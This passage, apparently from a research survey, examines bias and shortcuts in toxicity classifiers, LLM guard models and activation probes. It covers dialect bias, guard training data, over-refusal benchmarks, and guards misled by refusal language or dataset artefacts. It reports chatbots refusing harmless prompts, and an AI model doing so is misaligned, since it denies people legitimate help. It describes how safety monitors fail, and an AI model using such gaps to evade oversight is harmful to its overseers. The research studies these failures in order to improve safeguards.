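The classifier trained on the activists' labels showed a gap as large as most of the others. Racism in Waseem and Hovy's data was the only label assigned more often to white-aligned tweets, but the classifier trained on that data gave it to no more than 0.3% of tweets in either group. Most of the racist examples in the training data were anti-Muslim, so the data contained little anti-Black language.

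### Dialect, vocabulary or real abuse

A higher rate of flags doesn't by itself show bias, because even a perfect classifier would flag more black-aligned tweets if they really contained more abuse. Neither team had people check how many tweets in the large collections were abusive, and Sap and colleagues say they assume the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. A second problem is that the Blodgett model, which both teams used to infer dialect, relies on words. If it treats a swear word as a sign of African American English, it will pick out tweets with more swearing than speakers of the dialect typically use. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

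Their second experiment, in the last two columns, compared only tweets containing the same word, which reduced the influence of how often each group uses it. They expected the n-word to count as more hateful when white users wrote it. In most rows the ratio moves towards 1, so vocabulary explains part of the original gap.

But a ratio near 1 can be misleading here. The classifiers trained on the 2017 and Founta data gave practically every tweet with either word a toxic label, whichever group it came from, so the rest of the tweet could hardly make a difference. This also explains the 2.73 in the last column. Among tweets with "bitch", the Founta classifier labeled 7.4% of black-aligned and 2.7% of white-aligned ones hateful, but it labeled nearly all the others abusive, so the ratio only compares how often it chose one toxic label over another.

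When a classifier automatically flags a word, it affects the people who use that word most. The n-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, while "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5% respectively. Flagging all of these tweets would add about 3.3 percentage points to the gap between the groups. The total gap for the 2017 classifier, with hate and offensive language combined, was 13.8 points, so the two words would account for less than a quarter of it. Other swear words, harmless features of the dialect and real differences in abuse could contribute to the rest. Davidson and colleagues suspected that harmless features play a part but did not examine which words their classifiers relied on.

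Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, so this comparison didn't depend on dialect inferred by the Blodgett model. The 2017 classifier's average probability for "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. This ratio of about 1.5 is smaller than the one for inferred dialect, perhaps because many African Americans tweet in standard English. The comparison can't show whether the two groups' tweets were equally harmless.

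Their annotation experiment avoids that objection because it kept the tweets the same and changed only the information about them. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and had five workers rate each one, with separate groups of workers for each version of the task. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a hint about the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race. The workers answered "no", "maybe" or "yes", which counted as 0, 0.5 and 1.

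Workers who saw only the text of a tweet in African American English gave an average rating of 0.55 when asked whether it could offend anyone. A hint about dialect and instructions about race each lowered this average to 0.44. When asked whether the tweet offended them personally, workers gave an average of 0.33 with the text alone and 0.25 with the instructions about race, while the dialect hint made no significant difference. The choice of question therefore changed the ratings more than the dialect hint did. Workers also disagreed considerably, with any two giving the same answer about offending anyone 76% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.48).

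This is good evidence that missing context makes annotators harsher on the dialect, but it doesn't show that the lower ratings are correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues point out that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. By contrast, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that naming the dialect often makes language models more biased.

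### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied why people judge the same text differently. They had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts: five anti-Black, five in African American English, and five vulgar but not aimed at anyone's identity. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs.

The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive and less racist they found the anti-Black posts (correlations of −0.51 and −0.57). People who considered hate speech harmful rated the same posts as more offensive (0.45). Race made less difference, with Black participants rating the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59. A team that recruits annotators of different races may therefore still have a pool that leans towards one set of beliefs.

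The pattern reversed for dialect. Conservative participants and those who scored high on racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A pool with many such annotators would both miss attacks on Black people and flag harmless posts by Black people. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs than to the ratings of those who scored low.

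The 15 posts were a small, hand-picked set. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts. These correlations can't show that the beliefs caused the ratings, but the ratings become part of a dataset either way.

### Moderation services and guard models since 2025

Most of the dialect evidence comes from small classifiers trained on old Twitter data. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial services: Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation API, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai. They studied the groups that comments mention, not the dialect of the author, so their work is closer to the problem of identity terms. Their main measure, demographic parity, is the difference between two groups in the share of comments that a service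 flags:

| *P*(flagged | minority group) − *P*(flagged | majority group) |

All four services had their largest gaps for sexual orientation. OpenAI's gap between comments about heterosexual people and comments about others was 13.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for gender and 5.1 for ethnicity. Google's service had the smallest gaps, but it also flagged a much higher share of comments than the others, and a service that flagged everything would have no gap. The measure also doesn't account for whether the comments deserved a flag. Achara and Chhabra tried to correct for this by repeating the comparison on comments that a separate model rated as negative about the group, and the gaps remained largest for sexual orientation.

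The results also depended on the cut-off. When they raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective became more even-handed and Google's service less so.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested how dialect affects filters that screen requests to image generators. GPT-5.4 rewrote 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in five dialects of English, so that each rewrite asked for the same picture as the original. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether one group writes more abuse. However, no native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, which may exaggerate or stereotype the dialects.

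NSFW-T, a small open-source filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate was about the same for Indian English as for standard American English, and 7.5 points lower for Jamaican English. OpenAI's Moderation API almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it caught only 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard American English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

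To test whether the filters were reacting to unusual text in general, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals, as measured by a text model, as the dialect versions were. Typos barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so it was apparently reacting to features of the dialects. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's service. Its detection fell by 1.2 points with typos matched to African American English and by 2.8 points with typos matched to Jamaican English, more than half of the drop seen with Jamaican English itself.

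They also showed that a dialect gap can arise without biased annotators. Each prompt kept its label when it was rewritten, so the labels were the same in all dialects. A filter trained only on the standard English prompts still had an average gap of 11.5 points in false positives between standard English and the dialects, although the gap varied widely between training runs. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the gap was about 0.1 points. The experiment suggests that plenty of English training data is not enough if hardly any of it is in the dialect. This may weaken Sabadin and colleagues' argument that a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation for the penalty on African American English, since English has more training data than any other language.

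Researchers have tested guard models more across languages than across dialects. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two recent multilingual guard models, on hateful and harmless texts with similar wording in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful texts from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a dialect gap in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. These models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on texts in African American English than on texts in white mainstream English.

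### One classifier as annotator, filter and examiner

With Perspective, researchers could skip annotation and get a result in a tenth of a second. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 140 used it to measure toxicity, so anything it missed or wrongly flagged became part of their findings.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective while people were using it, without version numbers, and said it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020 to test how often language models produce toxic text. Gehman's team had taken about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. A language model receives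 the prompt and writes its own continuation, which Perspective then scores.

Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop that they report as 49%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had changed the other way. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

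The new scores may well have been better, since slang changes and earlier versions had known biases. But a language model tested in 2023 would look less toxic than one tested in 2020 even if the two wrote identical text. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, had collected its Perspective scores at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts of all 37 models, 24 changed places in the main toxicity ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd (first is least toxic). UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had its average worst score over 25 continuations fall from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication.

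Retraining left visible signs, but errors are harder to see when Perspective supplies both the training labels and the test. Hartmann and colleagues describe this as a common pattern. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label toxicity datasets, trained classifiers on those datasets, and then tested the classifiers against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled.

Suppose that Perspective labels 1,000 comments and gets 80 wrong, flagging 50 harmless comments in dialect and missing 30 veiled insults. If these labels are then used as the answer key for testing new classifiers, a classifier that copies all of Perspective's decisions scores 100%, although only 920 of its answers are right. A classifier that judges every comment correctly scores 92%. A developer who relies on this test will choose the copy, because the test measures how often a classifier agrees with Perspective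 rather than how often it is right. More comments labeled by Perspective wouldn't help, because their labels would have the same kinds of error.

Filtering training data hides a classifier's mistakes in a different way. Google, DeepMind and Cohere have reported using Perspective or a similar process to remove toxic text from language models' training data. If the filter also removes harmless text in African American English, the model will be trained on less of the dialect and will probably write it less often and less well. Perspective then gives the model's output a low toxicity score, which looks like a success because the score doesn't measure how well the model writes the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters do remove African American English disproportionately, and that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. Filtering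 alone doesn't explain those shares, which also depend on how much of the dialect was in the text before filtering.

Hartmann and colleagues base their account of this circle on how the surveyed papers used Perspective and on earlier studies of its biases. They did not measure how much error each step adds. They also note that closed competitors may be no better than Perspective, whose faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Escaping the circle requires testing against labels from another source, such as the hand-labelled random tweets in *HateDay*, on which Perspective did poorly.

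Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of 2026 and is offering users no help in moving to another tool. It stopped taking requests for access and higher quotas after February, and it gives lower demand for a standalone service as one reason for the closure. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old texts, so researchers won't be able to compare studies that used different versions unless someone has already scored their texts with the same version. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

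Jigsaw's labels will remain in use through Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, which was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has its own categories, but users access its latest model through a name that stays the same when the model changes, so the problem of silent updates could recur. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma instead use a definition of harm from a written policy in the prompt. Users can see and change that policy, but this means two studies that use the same guard model may measure different things.

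## How language models generate guard training data

Training a guard model requires examples of harmful requests and harmful responses, and real chat logs contain few of either. Harmful responses are especially scarce because developers train chatbots to refuse. Most teams therefore have language models write the examples. These teams usually get the harmful texts from one model or instruction and the harmless ones from another, so any difference in style between the two sources predicts the label.

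### Writing the prompts and responses

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard of the same name and its dataset, WildGuardMix. The training part has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. Only 1,888, about 2%, are prompts from logs of real conversations. Another 9,491 come from older datasets written by people, and language models wrote nearly everything else.

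For the harmful prompts, the researchers listed narrow topics in 13 categories of harm and asked GPT-4 for realistic requests on each topic that a language model should refuse. For the harmless ones, they asked GPT-4 for requests that only sound harmful, such as "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" They also rewrote prompts of both kinds as jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a chatbot's safety training. The jailbreaks include 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless prompts, so a classifier can't infer the label from the jailbreak style alone. The direct prompts are less balanced, with 16,513 harmful and 6,017 harmless.

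Rao and colleagues sent each prompt to eight models with an added instruction to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the team re-sorted any that didn't match their instruction. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 95% of the refusal labels and 92% of the labels for harmful prompts, but only 82% of the labels for harmful responses. The finished set pairs each of 10,551 harmful prompts with one refusal and one compliant response. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse even when told to comply, so the harmful responses probably came mostly from the more compliant models.

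Qwen Team had the same difficulty and generated unsafe responses for its guard with base models, which have learned to continue text but not to behave as assistants. A guard trained on this data might partly learn to tell a base model's prose from an assistant's.

For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected prompts from existing datasets and had Mistral-7B-v0.1, an older model that complied with many harmful requests, write the responses. This produced too few refusals, so they had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 safe responses to harmful prompts. Some of these refuse, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or redirect the conversation. The finished dataset has 34,248 items, including 17,368 prompts with responses. Because Mistral wrote both safe and unsafe responses while Gemma's were all meant to be safe, a classifier trained on the dataset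 could learn to treat Gemma's style as a sign of safety.

Twelve annotators labelled each Aegis conversation as a whole. When they labelled one unsafe, the problem might be only in the prompt, so three language models voted on whether the response was unsafe too. Refusals counted as safe. In one comparison, a guard trained with these votes had an F1 of 0.75 for responses in WildGuard's test set, compared with 0.51 for a guard trained without them. However, Ghosh and colleagues chose the voting models and their instructions by how well the votes matched WildGuard's verdicts, so WildGuard's errors could have carried over into Aegis 2.0, as Perspective's did into other datasets. Gemma was also one of the three voters.

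GR-Train, the third dataset, is mostly a reworking of the first, WildGuardMix. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built it for *GuardReasoner* by merging four existing datasets into 127,544 items, 68% of them from WildGuardMix. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, the response if there was one, and the existing labels, and had it write reasoning that led to those labels. Guards trained on GR-Train write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Because GPT-4o was given the labels, its reasoning couldn't correct a wrong label or remove an artefact.

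### Questions and commands

*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) ranked the tokens in WildGuard's training prompts by local mutual information, which favours tokens that are both frequent and closely tied to a label. The top five tokens for "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Those for "harmful" included "Write", "Create" and "Generate". A typical safe prompt was "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?", while a typical harmful one told the model to write a blog post shaming a teenager.

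The instructions to GPT-4 probably explain much of this, since the instruction for harmless prompts used a question as its example. Prompts written by people may also have contributed, because Rao and colleagues took 6,000 harmless prompts from a collection of ordinary requests for help, which people often phrase as questions. Phrasing a prompt as a question or a command doesn't make it harmless or harmful. "Write a poem about my dog" is a harmless command, and people can ask for harmful instructions in a polite question.

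To test whether guards rely on such words, Tasawong and colleagues made meaningless strings from the 100 words most closely tied to the harmful label. The more of these words a string contained, the more often WildGuard flagged it. NemoGuard, a guard trained on Aegis 2.0, behaved similarly with the words tied to "harmful" in its own training data. Strings of random words didn't have this effect. The test shows that words can change a verdict without a sentence around them, but it probably overstates the problem for real prompts, because nobody sends such strings and some of the words, such as "controversial" and "against", are a little suspicious in themselves. Words tied to "safe" contributed to the opposite error of clearing harmful prompts, and NemoGuard cleared many more of these than WildGuard did.

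### Precision on different benchmarks

Two benchmarks built to find chatbots that refuse too much are also useful for testing guards. *XSTest* (2023) includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. It attributes false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to certain words and phrases.

By 2024, the best chatbots could answer almost all of those 250 prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, generated a larger and harder set. Mixtral wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote every prompt as five borderline ones. Three other models voted on which of these were safe, which left about 80,000. A hard subset of around 1,000 contains prompts that at least three of the largest or newest chatbots had refused. Across 32 chatbots, the rank correlation between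 refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so safer chatbots also tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

Tasawong and colleagues tested WildGuard on six benchmarks. For OR-Bench's safe prompts, they used only the hard subset. They also calculated the share of each prompt's words that were among the 100 words most closely tied to each label in WildGuard's training data. The last two columns give the average shares for safe prompts.

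| Prompts | Recall | Precision | Words tied to "safe" | Words tied to "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training data | – | – | 33.0% | 16.5% |
| XSTest | 91.5% | 98.4% | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| WildGuard's own test set | 85.1% | 92.6% | 17.5% | 27.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 99.0% | 68.8% | 3.7% | 31.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 95.8% | 58.2% | 7.3% | 26.3% |
| ToxicChat | 91.2% | 57.4% | 10.7% | 23.8% |
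| OR-Bench | 99.2% | 39.9% | 14.6% | 29.8% |

The share of harmful texts in a test set affects precision, but it can't explain the gap in WildGuard's precision between XSTest, its own test set and OR-Bench. The published figures imply about three wrong flags among XSTest's 250 safe prompts (1%) and about 50 among the 945 harmless prompts in WildGuard's test set (5%). For OR-Bench, they imply roughly 1,000 wrong flags if the test used the 683 harmful prompts that appear in another of Tasawong and colleagues' experiments, which would mean that WildGuard flagged most of OR-Bench's hard subset.

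Tasawong and colleagues attribute the differences to keywords. XSTest fits this explanation well, since its safe prompts have almost the same mix of words as those in the training data. JailbreakBench also fits, since its safe prompts are commands with very few words tied to "safe", and WildGuard wrongly flagged nearly half of them.

A simple keyword explanation doesn't fit the comparison between WildGuard's test set and OR-Bench well. In their safe prompts, the share of words tied to "safe" differs by only about three percentage points and the share tied to "harmful" by about two, but WildGuard's precision differs by 53 points. JailbreakBench has the least favourable words of all the test sets, but precision was still much higher there than on OR-Bench. WildGuard also caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, even though an average of 36.2% of their words are tied to "safe", a higher share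 than in the safe training prompts.

The high score on XSTest may have another cause. Rao and colleagues modelled many of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's categories, and Ghosh and colleagues treat XSTest as similar to WildGuard's training data. A guard trained on harmless questions about fictional people's private data should do well on similar questions, whether or not it relies on the word "What".

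### Subtracting the effect of keywords

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the keyword effect from WildGuard's verdicts, using a method called counterfactual inference. They shuffled the words of a prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords, and ran the guard on the result. They then subtracted part of that score from the score for the original prompt:

corrected score = *f*(*X*) − *α* × *λ* × *f*(shuffled *X*)

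*f* is the guard's raw score before conversion to a probability, *λ* is a weight based on the share of keywords in the prompt, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that a score above zero means "harmful", and that a harmless prompt scores 0.4 in its original order and 1.5 when shuffled. If *λ* is 0.3 and *α* is 1, the correction subtracts 0.45, the score falls to −0.05, and the guard clears the prompt. The same correction would leave a clearly harmful prompt that scores 3.0 above zero, but the guard would also clear a harmful prompt with an original score of 0.4.

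The averages over the six benchmarks show the same trade-off:

| Correction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 93.6% | 0.796 |
| Words tied to "harmful", *α* = 0.6 | 72.7% | 90.9% | 0.808 |
| Words tied to "harmful", *α* = 1 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 0.802 |
| Words tied to "safe", *α* = 0.6 | 67.0% | 94.6% | 0.784 |
| Words tied to "safe", *α* = 1 | 65.1% | 95.0% | 0.772 |

Correcting for words tied to "harmful" prevents some wrongful flags but lets more harmful prompts through. Correcting for words tied to "safe" does the reverse. The best F1 is only about one point higher than without correction, partly because a shuffled prompt still reveals its topic, so the method also subtracts legitimate evidence. A developer could get a similar trade-off by making any guard more or less strict, and the table doesn't show whether this correction loses less recall than that simpler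 adjustment would for the same gain in precision. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that correcting verdicts afterwards is not enough and recommend dealing with shortcuts during training.

### Do the benchmarks agree on what is harmful?

A guard can also lose precision because a benchmark's definition of harm differs from the one its developers used. Rao and colleagues warn that other guards may score lower on their test set for this reason, and the same applies to WildGuard on other people's tests. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but block diagnoses. A guard trained to block medical questions would make many "errors" under that policy even if it had perfectly learned the policy it was trained on.

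Qwen Team's guard gives an idea of how much a difference in policy can matter. Users can treat its "controversial" verdict as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching the largest version from strict to loose raised its F1 from 0.69 to 0.83 on ToxicChat and from 0.69 to 0.81 on OpenAI's test set, but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.76 on the test set of the first Aegis dataset. The guard was the same in both modes, so these changes of 12 to 15 points came entirely from counting "controversial" as safe instead of unsafe. WildGuard's F1 is 32 points lower on OR-Bench than on its own test set, and a difference in policy could plausibly account for a good part of that gap.

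OR-Bench's labels are particularly open to disagreement because its safe prompts began as harmful ones. One prompt labeled safe asks how to legally bring prohibited items into a secure area for a demonstration. Some labels are probably wrong even by Cui and colleagues' own standard. When they compared the three-model vote with expert labels, the vote had approved 16% of the harmful prompts. They estimate that at most about 1.8% of the approved prompts are harmful, or up to 1,440 of the 80,000. Chatbots are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so the hard subset, which was chosen by refusals, may contain a much higher share of them. Some of the flags counted as WildGuard's errors may therefore be correct.

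Tasawong and colleagues' results for other guards also suggest that WildGuard's training data is only part of the explanation. All six guards they tested wrongly flagged many OR-Bench prompts, with precision between 38.6% and 72.5%, and below 53% for five of them. The guards were trained on several different datasets, so an artefact in WildGuardMix can't be the main reason unless the other datasets share it. The hard subset contains prompts that safety-trained models refuse, and guards are safety-trained models too. Keywords probably contribute to the errors, but these comparisons can't separate their effect from the effects of policy, wrong labels and the way Cui and colleagues chose the prompts. Isolating the effect of keywords would require safe questions and safe commands on the same subjects, labelled under one policy.

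### Refusals in the training data

The work on keywords covers only prompts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked at responses, starting with an audit of how the labels for refusal and harm coincide. Their counts cover responses to harmful prompts:

| Response and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
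| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

Every refusal in WildGuardMix is labeled "harmless", and only 0.58% of refusals in GR-Train are labeled "harmful". A program that labeled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would be right for 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. A guard can therefore reach a low loss on them without learning much about what makes a response harmful. Most of GR-Train comes from WildGuardMix, so the two datasets are not independent evidence.

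The labels may all be correct, since a response that really refuses a harmful request is normally harmless. But a response can contain refusal language and still be harmful. Rao and colleagues' definition counts some responses that resemble refusals as compliance. The zero in the table is partly a result of that definition, and it doesn't show how often harmful responses contain refusal language.

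Feng and colleagues then tested nine guards on harmful responses containing refusal language. Those trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train wrongly cleared more of them than two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Neutral text affected the WildGuardMix and GR-Train guards much less, which suggests that they were reacting to the refusal language and not to extra text in general. The researchers also developed a repair that switches off a small share of a guard's internal components without retraining it. Averaged over seven guards, the repair reduced the errors on WildGuard's test set by 79%, while F1 for ordinary responses fell by only 0.3 points. The repaired guards still recognised real refusals well.

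The repair is good evidence that the guards had learned a shortcut they mostly didn't need, but it doesn't show which training data the shortcut came from. For that, Feng and colleagues rely on a comparison between guards, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. WildGuard started from a Mistral model and GuardReasoner from Llama models. Liu and colleagues also trained GuardReasoner to write out its reasoning and gave it extra training on difficult examples, while Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned their guard with a method that adjusts only a small part of the model. Any of these differences could affect how a guard treats refusal language.

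Model size and reasoning look less likely as explanations. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones of the same family, but the smaller guard trained on Aegis-derived data, with 4 billion parameters, did better than WildGuard, with 7 billion. That 4-billion-parameter guard also writes out its reasoning, so reasoning can't be the whole cause either. However, the larger of Qwen Team's two tested guards made about as few of these errors as the Aegis guards, and the mix of refusals and harm labels in its training data is not public. NemoGuard's errors on prompts also show that Aegis 2.0 doesn't protect against every shortcut.

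It is also unclear why Aegis 2.0 would help. Feng and colleagues point to the variety of its 5,200 added responses, which go beyond stock refusals. A guard trained on many kinds of safe response may rely less on a few familiar phrases. But Ghosh and colleagues labelled refusals as safe too, so adding more of them should, if anything, strengthen the link between refusal language and the safe label.

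A controlled comparison would change only the training data. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) instead kept the base model and training data the same and compared guards with and without reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues have already trained a suitable pair of guards, one with the 5,200 added responses and one without. The guard without them had a slightly higher F1 for responses in WildGuard's test set (0.771 compared with 0.757) and a lower one on XSTest (0.847 compared with 0.883). These scores don't measure reliance on refusal language, and Feng and colleagues did not test either guard.

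## When a classifier recognises the dataset instead of the harm

Developers often build a training set by merging existing datasets. The harmful examples usually come from collections of attacks and the harmless ones from ordinary requests, emails or conversations, so many of the original datasets contain only one label. Any feature that identifies such a dataset then predicts the label. For example, every text in LLMail, a collection of email attacks, is malicious and has a subject line and a body. A classifier could therefore learn to treat the word "Subject" as a sign of an attack, unless another dataset supplies enough harmless emails in the same format.

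The wording patterns in WildGuardMix came from a few frequent words, such as "What" and "Write". In a merged dataset, a classifier can identify a text's source from its layout, length, spelling and subject together, even if no single word stands out, and removing one of these clues leaves the others.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how much ordinary evaluations overestimate classifiers trained on such mergers. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts for language models, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" covers requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or other document to hijack an AI system that reads it. Because the texts are prompts rather than social media posts, the results may not carry over to toxic comments,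 although Razo and Kübler also found that the source of a text mattered a great deal there.

The classifiers were probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a larger model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the 4,096 activations in the final layer at the end of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression on them.

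In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles the texts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this for each part. With a merger, every part contains texts from practically every dataset, so a clue to a text's origin works as well in the test as in training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage:

1. Take one dataset out of the collection, such as the 10,000 emails from the company Enron.
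2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that it has never seen.
4. Put the dataset back and repeat with the next one.

Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompt, which made 17 rounds. The AUC calculated from all the predictions together was 0.912, compared with 0.996 in cross-validation. In other words, the chance that a random harmless prompt scored above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For Gemma-3-27B the AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920, and for two small Qwen models it fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's work to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, also concludes that distribution shift remains difficult for probes and for language models used as classifiers.

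Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on a dataset with one that had not:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
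| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little, especially for Deepset, whose test set has only 116 texts. When Fomin left Enron out of the training data, the probe flagged 17% of Enron's ordinary business emails. This may be partly because the other two datasets that contain emails consist almost entirely of attacks.

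It is hard to predict which datasets a probe will fail on. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, without training on that dataset. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the cut-off rather than from the probe ranking texts badly. Fomin counted scores above 0.5 as malicious, but the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on which dataset was left out. A company installing a classifier also can't know the best cut-off for its own traffic without labelling some of it.

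### Can a probe name the dataset?

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a text came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest dataset about 14%. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will match a concept people can recognise. Some developers also use such features to detect personal data.

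Other kinds of data are also easy to trace to their source dataset. In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced a test called "Name That Dataset" for collections of images. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated it with modern neural networks, which identified the source of a picture 84.7% of the time when choosing among three large collections. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) did the same with chatbot conversations. Using only the users' messages, a probe reached 62.8% to 86.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

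An email from Enron and an attempt to extract a password differ in obvious ways, so it isn't surprising that a classifier can tell them apart. The harder question is whether a safety classifier relies on these differences. To investigate this, Fomin introduced a measure called retention, which compares a feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after one dataset has gone:

retention of feature *j* = the lowest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w*ⱼ(without *i*) / *w*ⱼ

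Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe trains on all the datasets. Leaving out Enron barely changes the weight, but leaving out Jayavibhav reduces it to 0.4. The feature's retention is 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2, so most of its influence depended on Jayavibhav. A retention near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever dataset is left out. A negative retention means the feature switches from a sign of harm to a sign of safety, or the reverse.

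Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama, the count would be 7 with a threshold of 0.3 and 28 with 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 features were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious texts as in harmless ones, so they looked like reasonable signs of harm. One of them kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. Counting how often a feature occurs with each label, as in the word rankings for toxic comments, would not have exposed these six.

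However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contained attacks in tool output, a feature that correctly detected such attacks would also lose its weight when that dataset was missing. Removing all 14 features also barely changed the average AUC on datasets with both labels, which fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features compensated, and explicitly does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues report a more recognisable example of a shortcut in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, where instructions about academic formatting predicted "harmless" in their synthetic training data.

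### Seven remedies that didn't close the gap

Fomin tested seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. Six were tested with Llama, and the last one in the table with Gemma. The figures are changes in overall accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
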